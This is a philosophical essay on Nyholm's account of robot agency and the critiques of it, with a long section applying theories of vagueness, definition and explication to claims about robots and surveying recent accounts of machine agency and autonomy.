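Durt agrees with Nyholm that human agency and robot agency are very different, and that people, including some who write about robots, often fail to distinguish them. But he objects that Nyholm traces the difference in agency to a difference in nature without making either nature clear.

Durt wants Nyholm to clarify the term "robot", even if a precise definition is impossible. He would have liked Nyholm to explain how robots are related to AI and to discuss borderline cases, such as certain kinds of chatbot, because that would have helped to show what Nyholm considers essential to a robot.

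Asking whether a chatbot is a robot might clarify Nyholm's view. If he excluded chatbots because they have no body to move, then a body would be essential to being a robot, and he could explain how it contributes to a robot's distinctive agency. If he included them, a moving body could not be what makes an inner life robotic. He would have to look for the explanation in the software, and perhaps apply it to a program on an ordinary office computer too. We would learn more about his view from either answer than from a precise definition that came with no explanation of why its conditions mattered.

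Nyholm describes human beings as embodied, "with not only human minds, but also human bodies". Durt remarks that hardly anybody will disagree with this, and that it does little to clarify what is at stake. The description also uses the word "human" to say what human beings are. And since the usual definition of a robot includes having a body, embodiment can't be the difference between us and robots. Nyholm does mention our distinctive types of bodies and brains, along with our biological and cultural features, but he needs to say which of these give us a kind of agency that robots lack.

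Durt makes a similar complaint about what Nyholm calls the book's "overarching argument". Nyholm argues that our minds, ethics and laws developed before there were robots, so they are not ideal for dealing with robots, and this puts us at risk. For our own sake, we should therefore adapt either robots to our minds or our minds to robots. Nyholm says the exact details of how our minds evolved do not matter much, because the argument is very general. Durt agrees, and even thinks Nyholm could drop the premise about history. But Durt says details begin to matter once we ask how to adapt to robots. For instance, we may not have to become more like robots, and could simply learn to interact with specific robots in view of their capabilities.

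Durt's last suggestion also supports Nyholm's method of looking at particular machines. Someone who wants to know how to behave around a delivery robot needs to know what it can detect and how quickly it stops, and they would learn neither from a clearer general concept of "robot". Durt's objection is strongest where Nyholm departs from that method.

### A reply on Nyholm's behalf

Nyholm could use his own method to reply that "the nature of a robot" is shorthand for the features of whichever machine is under discussion. A self-driving car has a narrow kind of agency because its makers designed its sensors and software for driving. It defers to people because its makers also built in ways for them to take control. A human driver can change her mind about the journey, take up another project and answer for how she drove. These features explain the difference in agency, and we can check them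 by examining the car and talking to the driver, without first defining "robot" or "human being".

This answers a good part of Durt's objection. A list of relevant features gives the clarification he asked for, and he did not ask for a definition that settles every case. A short working definition like Schroeder's would also be easy to add. Readers would then know that the book is about machines that move, and that Nyholm leaves open whether his claims also apply to chatbots.

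The reply works less well for humanoid robots, which take up most of the book's second half. Morales accepts that people are unmistakably different from self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. But he says the difference becomes less clear as robots' bodies come to resemble ours more and robots become more integrated into our culture. Nyholm could answer that a robot with realistic skin can still have an ordinary control program, so looking human doesn't make it an agent of our kind. That is true, but then the difference lies in the control program, while the features Nyholm gave for human beings were bodies, brains, minds, biology and culture.

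The reply also loses some generality, because a claim about the features of current robots may not hold for different robots built later. If someone builds Oscar, Putnam's robot with a human psychology, we won't be able to infer whether he can answer criticism from the fact that today's cars can't. Nyholm could accept this limit, since he says he is mainly concerned with existing or foreseeable robots.

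He would find it harder to rescue the claim about inner life in this way. He would have to name a feature of current robots and explain why it makes their inner life, if they have one, different from that of every animal. He might say, as Long does, that they have no needs of their own. That would be a better claim than "robotic in nature", because we could look for such needs in a particular machine and ask whether they matter. But it would no longer be a claim about robots as such, because a robot with needs of its own would be an exception.

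### Two other reviewers

Sand criticizes Nyholm's ethics, not the definition of "robot". For example, he questions Nyholm's use of Kant's "formula of humanity", which requires us to treat the humanity in people as an end and never merely as a means. Nyholm argues that the formula could require us to treat some robots with a degree of respect. Sand asks whether it does require this or only could, and what reason non-Kantians have to accept it. These questions would remain even if everyone agreed on which things were robots.

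Morales's criticism is much closer to Durt's. He too finds that Nyholm assumes a firm distinction between humans and robots without explaining the grounds for it. He finds two clues in the book: that humans and robots have different natures, and that humans combine embodiment with culture in a way that actual and foreseeable robots do not. But he can't tell whether the difference in nature is supposed to follow from the difference in embodiment and culture. Nor can he tell whether robots only lack these things now or could never have them.

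This version of the objection is more precise than Durt's because it identifies what Nyholm would have to clarify. If robots merely happen to lack human culture, his advice about how to treat them may stop applying as they change. If something prevents them from ever having it, he needs an argument to show what that is. Morales concludes that it is hard to know whether the advice applies to all robots or only to those that differ from us in obvious ways.

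He also raises the problem of how robot agency is related to agency in general. Robot agency may be a species of the genus agency, as a triangle is a species of polygon, set apart from other polygons by its three sides. Someone who holds this view should look for the feature that distinguishes robot agency from human agency. Alternatively, agency may be like colour. Red is one way of being coloured, but we don't get red by adding a separate ingredient to colour, and nothing can be red and green all over at the same time.

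Morales says the book moves between these models. The choice would matter for Oscar. On the colour model, nothing can have both robot agency and human agency, so if Oscar acts as a human being does, his agency is not robot agency, even though he is a robot. It would then be a mistake to define robot agency as the agency that robots have. On the other model, we would still have to find the feature that sets robot agency apart and see whether Oscar has it.

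Sand and Morales also describe Nyholm's view of agency differently. In Sand's description, whether robots are agents is partly a question about how we ought to allocate responsibility. In Morales's, what an agent can do depends on what it is. Both descriptions can be right if a robot's features determine what it can do and we then have some choice about whether to call this agency. The choice would still have consequences, since Nyholm, as Morales points out, thinks we ought to treat humanoid robots considerately because of the agency they exhibit. When we grant them agency of that sort, we take on an obligation as well as describing them, so we should know which machines we mean.

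### What has changed since

The 2023 chapter supplies some of what Durt asked for. Nyholm et al. give the usual definition of a robot and explain that "robot" and "artificial intelligence" do not always refer to the same things. Their example is the Roomba, which is a robot by most definitions but has very limited AI. They define a social robot as one designed to interact with human beings in interpersonal ways, and a humanoid robot as one designed to look and behave like a human being.

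The chapter is unclear about whether a machine needs a body to be a robot, although its own definition requires one. It introduces Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT as "disembodied 'bots'" of related interest, which suggests that they are not robots. Later it calls disembodied chatbots "examples of social robots or bots".

The chapter does better when it compares particular things. It says that a large language model outputs the words it computes as most likely to come next, while a human conversation partner has intentions, plans and desires and can take on obligations. One can dispute this account of language models, but it specifies the supposed difference, and readers can assess it without deciding whether ChatGPT is a robot. Nyholm had already recommended this approach in 2020. The chapter shows how to answer Durt's demand for clarification, but it doesn't supply the missing account of a "robotic"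 inner life.

Gunkel's position has changed more. In *Robot Rights* he mainly followed other people's use of the word, but in *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023) he sets out to answer the question "What exactly is a robot?" He answers that robots fit neither of the categories, person and thing, into which our moral and legal thinking divides the world. They are artefacts, and so seem to be things, but they talk and interact with us as persons do. Safdari (2023), reviewing the book, quotes his description of what is neither thing nor person as "a monstrous excrescence that escapes the conceptual grasp of existing categories". Gunkel wants to replace both categories rather than fit robots into one of them.

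This does not define "robot" in a way that would sort machines into robots and non-robots. A river may also fit badly into both categories, and nobody thinks a river is a robot. Gunkel has also moved from uncertainty about which things the word covers, such as whether a smartphone is a robot, to uncertainty about whether a robot is a person or a thing. The second uncertainty would remain even if we had a complete list of robots, just as Putnam's question about Oscar's consciousness remained after he had described Oscar in full.

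*ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* ("Is a Robot a Person, a Thing or Something Else?"; 清水 2025), a review essay, describes Gunkel's book as the last part of a trilogy on the moral and legal status of machines and connects it with the relational approach of *Robot Rights*. Neither Gunkel nor Nyholm could take an exact boundary from engineering, since ISO's new draft still doesn't specify how much autonomy a robot must have.

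Gunkel's most practical example suggests that lawmakers can manage without a precise definition of "robot". He told the Sentience Institute that twelve American states had given delivery robots the rights of pedestrians to settle who has right of way on pavements and crossings. The states did not have to decide whether the machines were persons. To specify which machines could use the crossings, they needed to describe only delivery robots, not robots in general.

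## Which claims survive a vague subject term

A sentence can be clearly true even if nobody can say exactly what its subject term covers. "Some children like chocolate" is true whatever age we choose as the end of childhood, but the number of children in a village depends on that age. Philosophers of vagueness test a sentence by checking whether it stays true under every reasonable way of drawing the boundary, and this test also works for claims about robots.

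### True wherever the line falls

The test comes from Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Very roughly, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words completely precise, and false if it is false on every such way. Otherwise it is indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. Philosophers call this theory supervaluationism. An admissible way of making a word precise must classify the clear cases correctly. It may count a man of 1.8 metres as tall or as not tall, but it must count a man of 2.1 metres as tall. Fine sees this as a way of avoiding pedantry, since "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

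Precisifications also have to respect the connections between cases. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indeterminate, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nobody can draw the boundary so that the blob falls on both sides. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "The blob is pink and small" is indeterminate, since we could draw both boundaries to include it.

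"Robot" has what Fine calls penumbral connections, which are logical links between claims that may each be borderline. Suppose engineers add an automatic function to a piloted drone and change nothing else. If the old drone was a robot, so is the new one, wherever we draw the line for how much automatic control a robot needs. We can be sure of this even if we are unsure whether either drone is a robot.

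### Four claims and four boundaries

The worked example below uses four definitions of "robot". The narrowest covers only machines with a body that carry out at least some movements automatically. The second adds machines that a person steers at every moment, such as the piloted drone. The third adds software such as web crawlers to the narrowest class, and the fourth adds xenobots to it.

Xenobots are clumps of living frog cells, less than a millimetre across, which a team of American biologists and computer scientists first reported in 2020. A computer program searched for shapes that would move, and a biologist then built some by hand from skin and heart muscle cells. The beating muscle pushes the clump along. People designed xenobots for a purpose, which makes them seem like robots, but they are made entirely of living tissue.

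The example also needs some assumed facts. A self-driving car heads for the destination its passenger chose and adjusts to the traffic it detects. A welding arm replays a recorded path and would go through the same motions even if the metal were missing. No machine or program feels anything. It is less obvious what to assume about xenobots, so the table gives the fourth claim twice, once assuming they feel nothing and once assuming they feel something, as a simple animal might. "Minimal agency" here means pursuing a goal and adjusting to the surroundings, and an "agent" is anything with at least that much.

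| Claim | Embodied machines only | Piloted machines added | Software added | Xenobots added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This car steers towards a goal | True | True | True | True | True |
| Some robots have minimal agency | True | True | True | True | True |
| All robots are agents | False | False | False | False | False |
| No robot has an inner life like an animal's (if xenobots feel nothing) | True | True | True | True | True |
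| No robot has an inner life like an animal's (if xenobots feel something) | True | True | True | False | Indeterminate |

The first claim doesn't contain the word "robot", so changing the meaning of that word can't affect it. The second is true because the car is a robot on all four readings and has minimal agency. The third is false because the welding arm is a robot on all four readings and is not an agent. The fourth depends on whether we assume xenobots feel anything. If they don't, there is no counterexample on any reading. If they do, the claim is true on the first three readings and false on the last.

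We can reach these verdicts more quickly because the first class lies inside each of the others, so a wider reading only adds members. If "some robots are F" is true on the narrowest reading, it stays true on all the wider ones, and if "all robots are F" is false on the narrowest reading, it stays false. But if "all robots are F" or "no robot is F" is true on the narrowest reading, it can become false on a wider one. To test such a claim, we have to check everything that any admissible reading would include.

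A complete version of the table would need many more columns, including one for each software update at which the drone might become a robot, but none of them would change a verdict. The car and the arm already settle the second and third claims, and we have assumed that no drone feels anything. The piloted drone is one of the hardest borderline cases of "robot", but classifying it doesn't affect whether these claims are true. It would affect the claim "Every robot does something that nobody is steering it to do", which is true on the narrowest reading of "robot" and false once we include piloted machines.

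### Which columns belong in the table

The software column raises a difficulty, because the crawler and the welding arm seem to be robots in different senses, which would make "robot" ambiguous and not just vague. Fine gives a similar rule for ambiguous sentences, counting a sentence as true if it is true on all its meanings. But he thinks we understand the two kinds of sentence differently. He compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures laid on top of one another, and a vague one to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it. Someone who says "robot" and means a physical machine has already chosen one meaning. For her, the software column only shows whether a listener who chose the wrong meaning would be misled, and on these four claims the listener would not be.

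The xenobot column is more controversial. Ziff held that mechanisms are not living things. If that is part of the meaning of "robot", then "robot" and "living thing" exclude each other wherever the line between them is drawn, as "pink" and "red" do. The column would then be inadmissible, and the fourth claim would be true whatever xenobots feel. If the two terms are independent, as "pink" and "small" are, the column is admissible.

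Usage gives some support for keeping the column. Newspapers called xenobots "living robots", and readers did not find this contradictory. Čapek's robots were also made of living matter. But a journalist can call a xenobot a robot loosely, as a travel agent calls France a hexagon, without expecting anyone to take it literally. So it is probably unclear whether the column is admissible.

The method has a general limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is normally unclear where the borderline cases begin, just as it is hard to say when twilight starts. If "admissible precisification" is itself vague, nobody can draw up a final list of columns. The lack of a final list hardly threatens the second and third claims, because each rests on an example that any sensible list would include. It is a serious problem for the fourth, which one more column could overturn.

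### If the boundary is sharp but hidden

Timothy Williamson holds that borderline sentences are either true or false. On his view, called epistemicism, "robot" already has a sharp boundary, and some software update turns the drone into a robot, but we can't know which one.

Williamson explains our ignorance of the boundary by saying that knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose the boundary falls between the drone's seventh automatic function and its eighth. Someone who says that the drone with seven functions is not a robot is right, but she would have said the same about the drone with eight and been wrong. She is therefore right only by luck, and does not know that the drone with seven is not a robot. The boundary depends on how a great many people use the word, and he thinks it is as unpredictable as the weather in the long term.

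According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many commentators concede that hidden boundaries are logically possible but think it would be a miracle if rough words like "red" sorted objects so finely. Hartry Field adds that a rational man can't be afraid that he has just passed the exact threshold of being old. An epistemicist can reply that if you bet on each of a man's birthdays that he won't become old that day, and he does become old on one of them, you must have lost a bet.

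Supervaluationism has an odd consequence of its own. "Some update turned the drone into a robot" is true on every precisification, since each one puts the boundary at some update. Yet we can't truly say of any particular update that it did this. Supervaluationists reply that they don't mean there is a sharp threshold, but critics find this evasive. "Some robots have minimal agency" doesn't have this problem, because we can point to the car as an example.

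For claims about robots, it makes little practical difference whether supervaluationism or Williamson's theory of vagueness is right. If a claim is true on every admissible way of making "robot" precise, it is true wherever Williamson's hidden boundary lies, provided that boundary is admissible. If the claim is true on some of these and false on others, supervaluationists say there is no fact about whether it is true, while Williamson says there is one but nobody can know it. Either way, we shouldn't assert the claim as it stands.

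Some general claims allow exceptions. "People have ten toes" remains acceptable after we meet someone with eleven, although "All people have ten toes" does not. Nyholm's remark that a robot's inner life is "robotic in nature" could be such a claim, in which case a feeling xenobot would only be an exception to it. But the remark would then tell us much less about a new borderline machine, which might be another exception.

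### Winning by definition

If vagueness makes a claim indeterminate, a definition can remove the vagueness, but it may also settle the claim by itself. If robots are artificial agents of a certain kind, as Ianniello and colleagues define them, then "All robots are agents" is true, but only because the welding arm no longer counts as a robot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. Stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head" only appears to settle the question. It substitutes a different question in the same words, and listeners may not notice because they think the speaker is applying a meaning the word already had.

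Replacing the word "robot" with its definition can reveal a change in meaning. If robots are defined as artificial agents of a certain kind, "All robots are agents" becomes "All artificial agents of that kind are agents", which is trivially true. This leaves open which of the machines that people used to call robots are agents.

A definition of "robot" that contains "not alive", such as the one Richards and Smart proposed for lawyers, makes "No robot is alive" true by stipulation and removes the xenobot column from the table. It doesn't establish "No robot feels anything" unless we add the premise that only living things can feel, which no definition of "robot" can supply. Someone who adopts the definition still has to argue for that premise, and the argument can go wrong in all the ways it could before.

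Stipulating a definition of "robot" is harmless when it limits the subject without mentioning the property in dispute. Defining "robots" as wheeled delivery machines, for example, does not settle whether they are agents. Stipulation can even be the right way to make some claims true. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates legal agency from moral agency, so that one can consider the first for a machine without presupposing the second. A legislature could make a delivery robot a legal agent by passing a law, much as the law gives companies legal standing, but it could not make the robot capable of pain in the same way.

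### Examples before definitions

Some philosophers have argued that we shouldn't start by asking for definitions. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a man who is prosecuting his father for murder and is sure that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is, and rejects his examples because they don't give the general form that makes pious acts pious. In a 1966 article on the dialogue, Peter Geach identified two assumptions in this way of arguing. One is that you can't know you are applying a word correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it. The other, which he thought followed from the first, is that examples are no use for finding out what the word means. He called this the Socratic fallacy.

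Geach objects that we know many things without being able to define the words we use to say them. A child can know that something in the kitchen is a chair long before she can define "chair", and most adults never learn to define it. If we had to define a word before we could recognise examples, we would have no examples against which to check a proposed definition. We reject "a machine with at least three programmable joints" as a definition of "robot" because it excludes robot vacuum cleaners, which we already know are robots.

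Scholars still argue about whether Socrates made the mistake. In his defence, Athenians disagreed about whether a son should prosecute his father, so pointing to agreed examples of piety would not have settled the question. The welding arm is an easy case, more like the chair, but Lycan's Henrietta, whose neurons surgeons replace with electronic parts, is more like Euthyphro's lawsuit. When a claim depends on her, it is reasonable to ask for a general account of what makes the difference. Durt's objection to Nyholm therefore survives Geach's argument, because Durt asked for clearer concepts rather than a precise definition.

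Friedrich Waismann had a different reason for doubting that definitions of everyday words could be complete. In a 1945 paper he imagined an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. We have no rule for deciding whether to still call it a cat, because nobody who used the word had such a case in mind. Waismann thought nearly all our words for things in the world are like this, and he called the feature open texture.

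Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness because a word can have it before any doubtful case turns up. Fine draws roughly the same distinction without Waismann's emphasis on what we can know. He says that "bald" would still be vague in one sense if everybody had either a full head of hair or none, because there could still be borderline cases. "Robot" was in a similar position before anyone built xenobots, which are made of frog cells. When the Robot Institute of America defined a robot as a kind of manipulator in 1979, it had no reason to say whether the manipulator could be made of such cells.

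If Waismann was right, nobody can fully define "robot", so if we had to define it first, we could never discuss robots. But his argument also counts against sweeping claims. The claim that no robot could ever have an inner life covers machines that nobody has imagined, so it relies on the least settled part of the word's meaning.

### Sharpening a word for a task

Rudolf Carnap, unlike Geach and Waismann, was mainly interested in how to improve a concept. He set out his method for this, explication, most fully in 1950. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, and it should have exact rules for its use. It should also be fruitful, which for a scientific concept means that it helps us formulate general laws. Finally, it should be simple, though Carnap ranked this requirement last.

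One of his examples is "fish", a word people once used for whales as well as cod. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because the animals it covers have much more in common, so more can be said that is true of all of them. Replacing "warm" with temperature was an even greater success, because it let scientists state laws that connect heat with pressure and volume.

Carnap's method lets us exclude clear cases of a term, while Fine's precisifications must keep them. Whales were once clear cases of "fish" for ordinary speakers, and zoologists excluded them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that we judge precisifications by their simplicity, conservativeness and fruitfulness, and that the best balance sometimes excludes former clear cases. So a philosopher may exclude the welding arm from "robot" if this leads to better theories. But that wouldn't show that people were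 wrong to deny that all robots are agents, since they were talking about a class that included the arm.

A more precise definition of "robot" is unlikely to be as fruitful as the zoologists' definition of "fish". Fish share an ancestry and a body plan, so we can learn something about one kind by studying another. A welding arm and a robot vacuum cleaner both have motors and a control program, but not much follows from that about what either can do. An exact definition of "robot" can still help with a particular task, such as counting the robots in factories, but we have little reason to expect laws that hold for all robots.

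Researchers can also have practical reasons for defining their terms precisely. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that their field uses these three terms in contradictory ways, which makes experiments hard to compare and slows the development of theory. They illustrate the differences with commands a person might give a household robot. "Pick up the toy car from under the table" leaves the robot uncertain if it can't see whether the car is there. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous if there are several apples. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because "thoroughly" doesn't specify how clean the table must be.

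The distinctions matter because the problems have different solutions. A robot that can't see the toy car should move and look again, but one that doesn't know which apple the speaker meant would do better to ask, since moving wouldn't tell it. A laboratory that classed both problems as "ambiguity" might test the wrong remedy. Sun and colleagues give examples of the confused usage, but they don't measure how much it has slowed anyone down. They define "uncertainty", "vagueness" and "ambiguity" because their claims are about those things, and they use "robot" throughout without defining it.

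### Testing one machine at a time

Philosophers can also ask whether a particular machine is an agent, rather than make a claim about robots as a class. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, offer a test for this. They define an action as behaviour that can be explained both by its causes, such as chemistry in a brain or an algorithm in a circuit, and by the agent's reasons for choosing it.

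On this account, a mosquito that bites does not act, because it would be unreasonable to suppose that it thought about its hunger and decided to do something about it. A hiccup is not an action either, though the person who hiccups is an agent. If she holds her breath to stop the hiccups, she acts. Her behaviour has causes in her nervous system, but we can also explain it by saying that she had heard the trick might work. Her reasons needn't be good, but it must be reasonable to attribute them to her, and they must be coherent enough to explain what she did.

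In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Hooker (2018) applied the test to an imaginary household robot. Its owner asks why it hasn't washed the dishes. The robot says that rust is forming in its joints and that water might make the rust worse. When the owner asks how it knows, it says that its mechanic found the rust at a check-up and advised it to keep away from water until it had a new coating. Hooker says that if the owner can routinely talk to the robot like this, he can rationally regard it as an agent, even if he knows the program well enough to predict everything the robot does. The robot doesn't need feelings or a reason for every movement of its arms, since people also brush their teeth without thinking about each stroke.

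The test does not depend on whether the thing is a robot. By this test, a xenobot is not an agent, because its swimming can be explained by cell biology but not by reasons of its own. The welding arm is not an agent either. The self-driving car is a harder case. Hooker and Kim say that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour and not a reason for it, so a car whose network only produces steering commands would fail. A car that could correctly explain why it had avoided the bridge would come closer to passing.

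The words "whose explanation was correct" matter more now than they did in 2018. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, whether or not that reason influenced what happened. Hooker's robot might cite rust when the real reason was a low battery. Conversation alone would not reveal this, so the owner would also have to check the robot's maintenance records and control system. Hooker and Kim recognise a version of this problem in their example of a self-driving ambulance. Its designer wants to use the siren to save time on non-emergency trips, and writes a separate instruction for each route and hour, so that each one applies too rarely to look harmful. Hooker and Kim say we have to judge the real reason behind all the instructions, which is to get patients there faster.

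They then draw a much bolder conclusion, that a truly autonomous machine can't behave unethically. They argue that reasons must be valid for anyone in the same position. If I lie just because deceiving someone is convenient, I am committed to everyone lying for that reason. But then nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer achieve my purpose. My reasons are therefore incoherent and can't explain what I did, so my lie was mere behaviour and not an action.

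This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as an explanation, but not on the word "robot". If a thief says he took a phone because he wanted to sell it, most people would think he had explained the theft, but Hooker and Kim have to say he hasn't. If a machine stole phones and gave the same reason, they would say it was not truly autonomous, so no machine, however badly it behaved, could be a counterexample to their claim that autonomous machines are ethical. Ziff's argument about robots that feel was protected from counterexamples in the same way. Hooker and Kim's definition of action is useful for testing a household robot, but their claim about autonomous machines comes too close to being true by definition.

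### The other words in the sentence

"Autonomous" causes more confusion in arguments about robot agency than "robot" does. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, say there is no perfect definition of "robot" and working definitions are enough to begin with. They devote their paper to "autonomy" instead. Engineers use the word descriptively, for what a machine can do without human control. In ethics it is a normative word for the freedom of a person who can answer for her actions. Someone who mistakes the first use for the second may conclude that a robot is responsible for an accident because its manufacturer calls it autonomous.

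To keep the uses apart, they arrange tools in six forms, according to whether a person or the tool supplies the energy, the movement and the control:

1. A hand axe gets everything from the person who swings it.
2. A machine supplies energy of its own and takes over some routine movements.
3. An automat belongs with machines such as looms and excavators, where people still set the aims and solve any problems.
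4. A tool with "embedded technical autonomy" solves some problems itself, like a social robot that replies to a sentence nobody had planned for.
5. A tool with "technical semi-autonomy" also sets some of its own aims.
6. A fully autonomous tool is still science fiction, and Funk and Coeckelbergh suggest that we might then stop calling it a tool.

Their example of the fifth form is a robot that notices its user often forgets his door key and starts playing memory games with him. It is debatable whether the robot has set its own aim, because its designers may have given it the aim of helping the user, and the games may only be a means to that. The line between the fourth and fifth forms is therefore vague, but the scheme at least gives us a question to ask about a machine, and we can ask it without knowing whether the machine is a robot.

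Hooker and Kim object to a related confusion between autonomy and independence. A California law defines autonomous vehicle technology by its ability to drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. A car can meet that definition without being able to give a reason for anything it does. So "This car is autonomous" may be true under California law and false in Hooker and Kim's sense, even when everyone agrees about the car itself.

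Redrawing the boundary of "robot" in four ways never changed the verdict on the claim that some robots are agents, but changing the standard for "agent" reverses it, even with "robot" kept at its narrowest. According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), some approaches in artificial intelligence count things as simple as thermostats as agents. By that standard the claim is true but hardly worth making. It is also true if an agent only has to pursue a goal and adjust to its surroundings. But Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within the rigid boundaries of objectives programmed by people. If they are right, no present robot is an agent, unless something other than its AI makes it one.

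Different professions often use the two ends of this range. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium in Montreal's IVADO network, Facal (2026) describes a tension between philosophers' use of "agent" and that of computer scientists, who often use the word without implying any subjectivity or moral responsibility. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise says that the conditions for agency in AI are much looser than those for human agency. It adopts a definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. The welding arm does not meet this condition, but the self-driving car plausibly does, since it would choose another turning if it learned that the usual one no longer led to its destination.

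Several recent accounts replace the question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of its agency. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) describes AI systems by how goal-directed and autonomous they are, and by how far they can affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and arrive at four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They apply these to a program that plays Go, two language models and Waymo's self-driving car. Only the car has the kind of body people expect of a robot, but all four systems can be compared on the same dimensions.

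A profile is more informative than a verdict on whether the car is an agent. It explains how the car can be impressive at driving but unable to do anything else, and it lets two people agree about the car even if they set the threshold for agency differently. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes that the adjective "agentic" has a similar advantage over the noun "agent", because it suits a property that comes in degrees.

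But sometimes we need a yes-or-no answer. Hooker thinks that if his household robot is an agent, its owner may not throw it away when he wants a new one, and the owner can't follow that rule to a degree. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) therefore combines the two approaches. It requires five elements for agency, including a standing intent, perception of the situation and revision in response to feedback. A system that lacks any of them may still react or optimise, but it is not an agent in this sense. Among systems that have all five, agency can be more or less complete. The threshold is a stipulation, and other writers will prefer a different one, but it is explicit enough for readers to dispute.

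"Inner life" needs clarifying too, though a clear definition would achieve less. "Like an animal's" is also loose, since dogs and sponges are both animals, and sponges have no nerve cells. The sentence is clear enough to discuss once the writer says she means felt experience of the sort a dog has.

We may still be unable to say whether the claim is true. The two xenobot rows in the table use "robot" and "inner life" in the same senses and differ only in what they assume about the frog cells. Putnam would say that for some beings there is no fact of this kind until we decide how to speak about them. Fine's theory allows such cases, because a decision about language can close a gap that comes from vagueness. But if a xenobot either feels pain or doesn't when someone cuts it, a decision about how to use "inner life" can't settle which, and the first xenobots' lack of nerve cells is better evidence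 than any definition.
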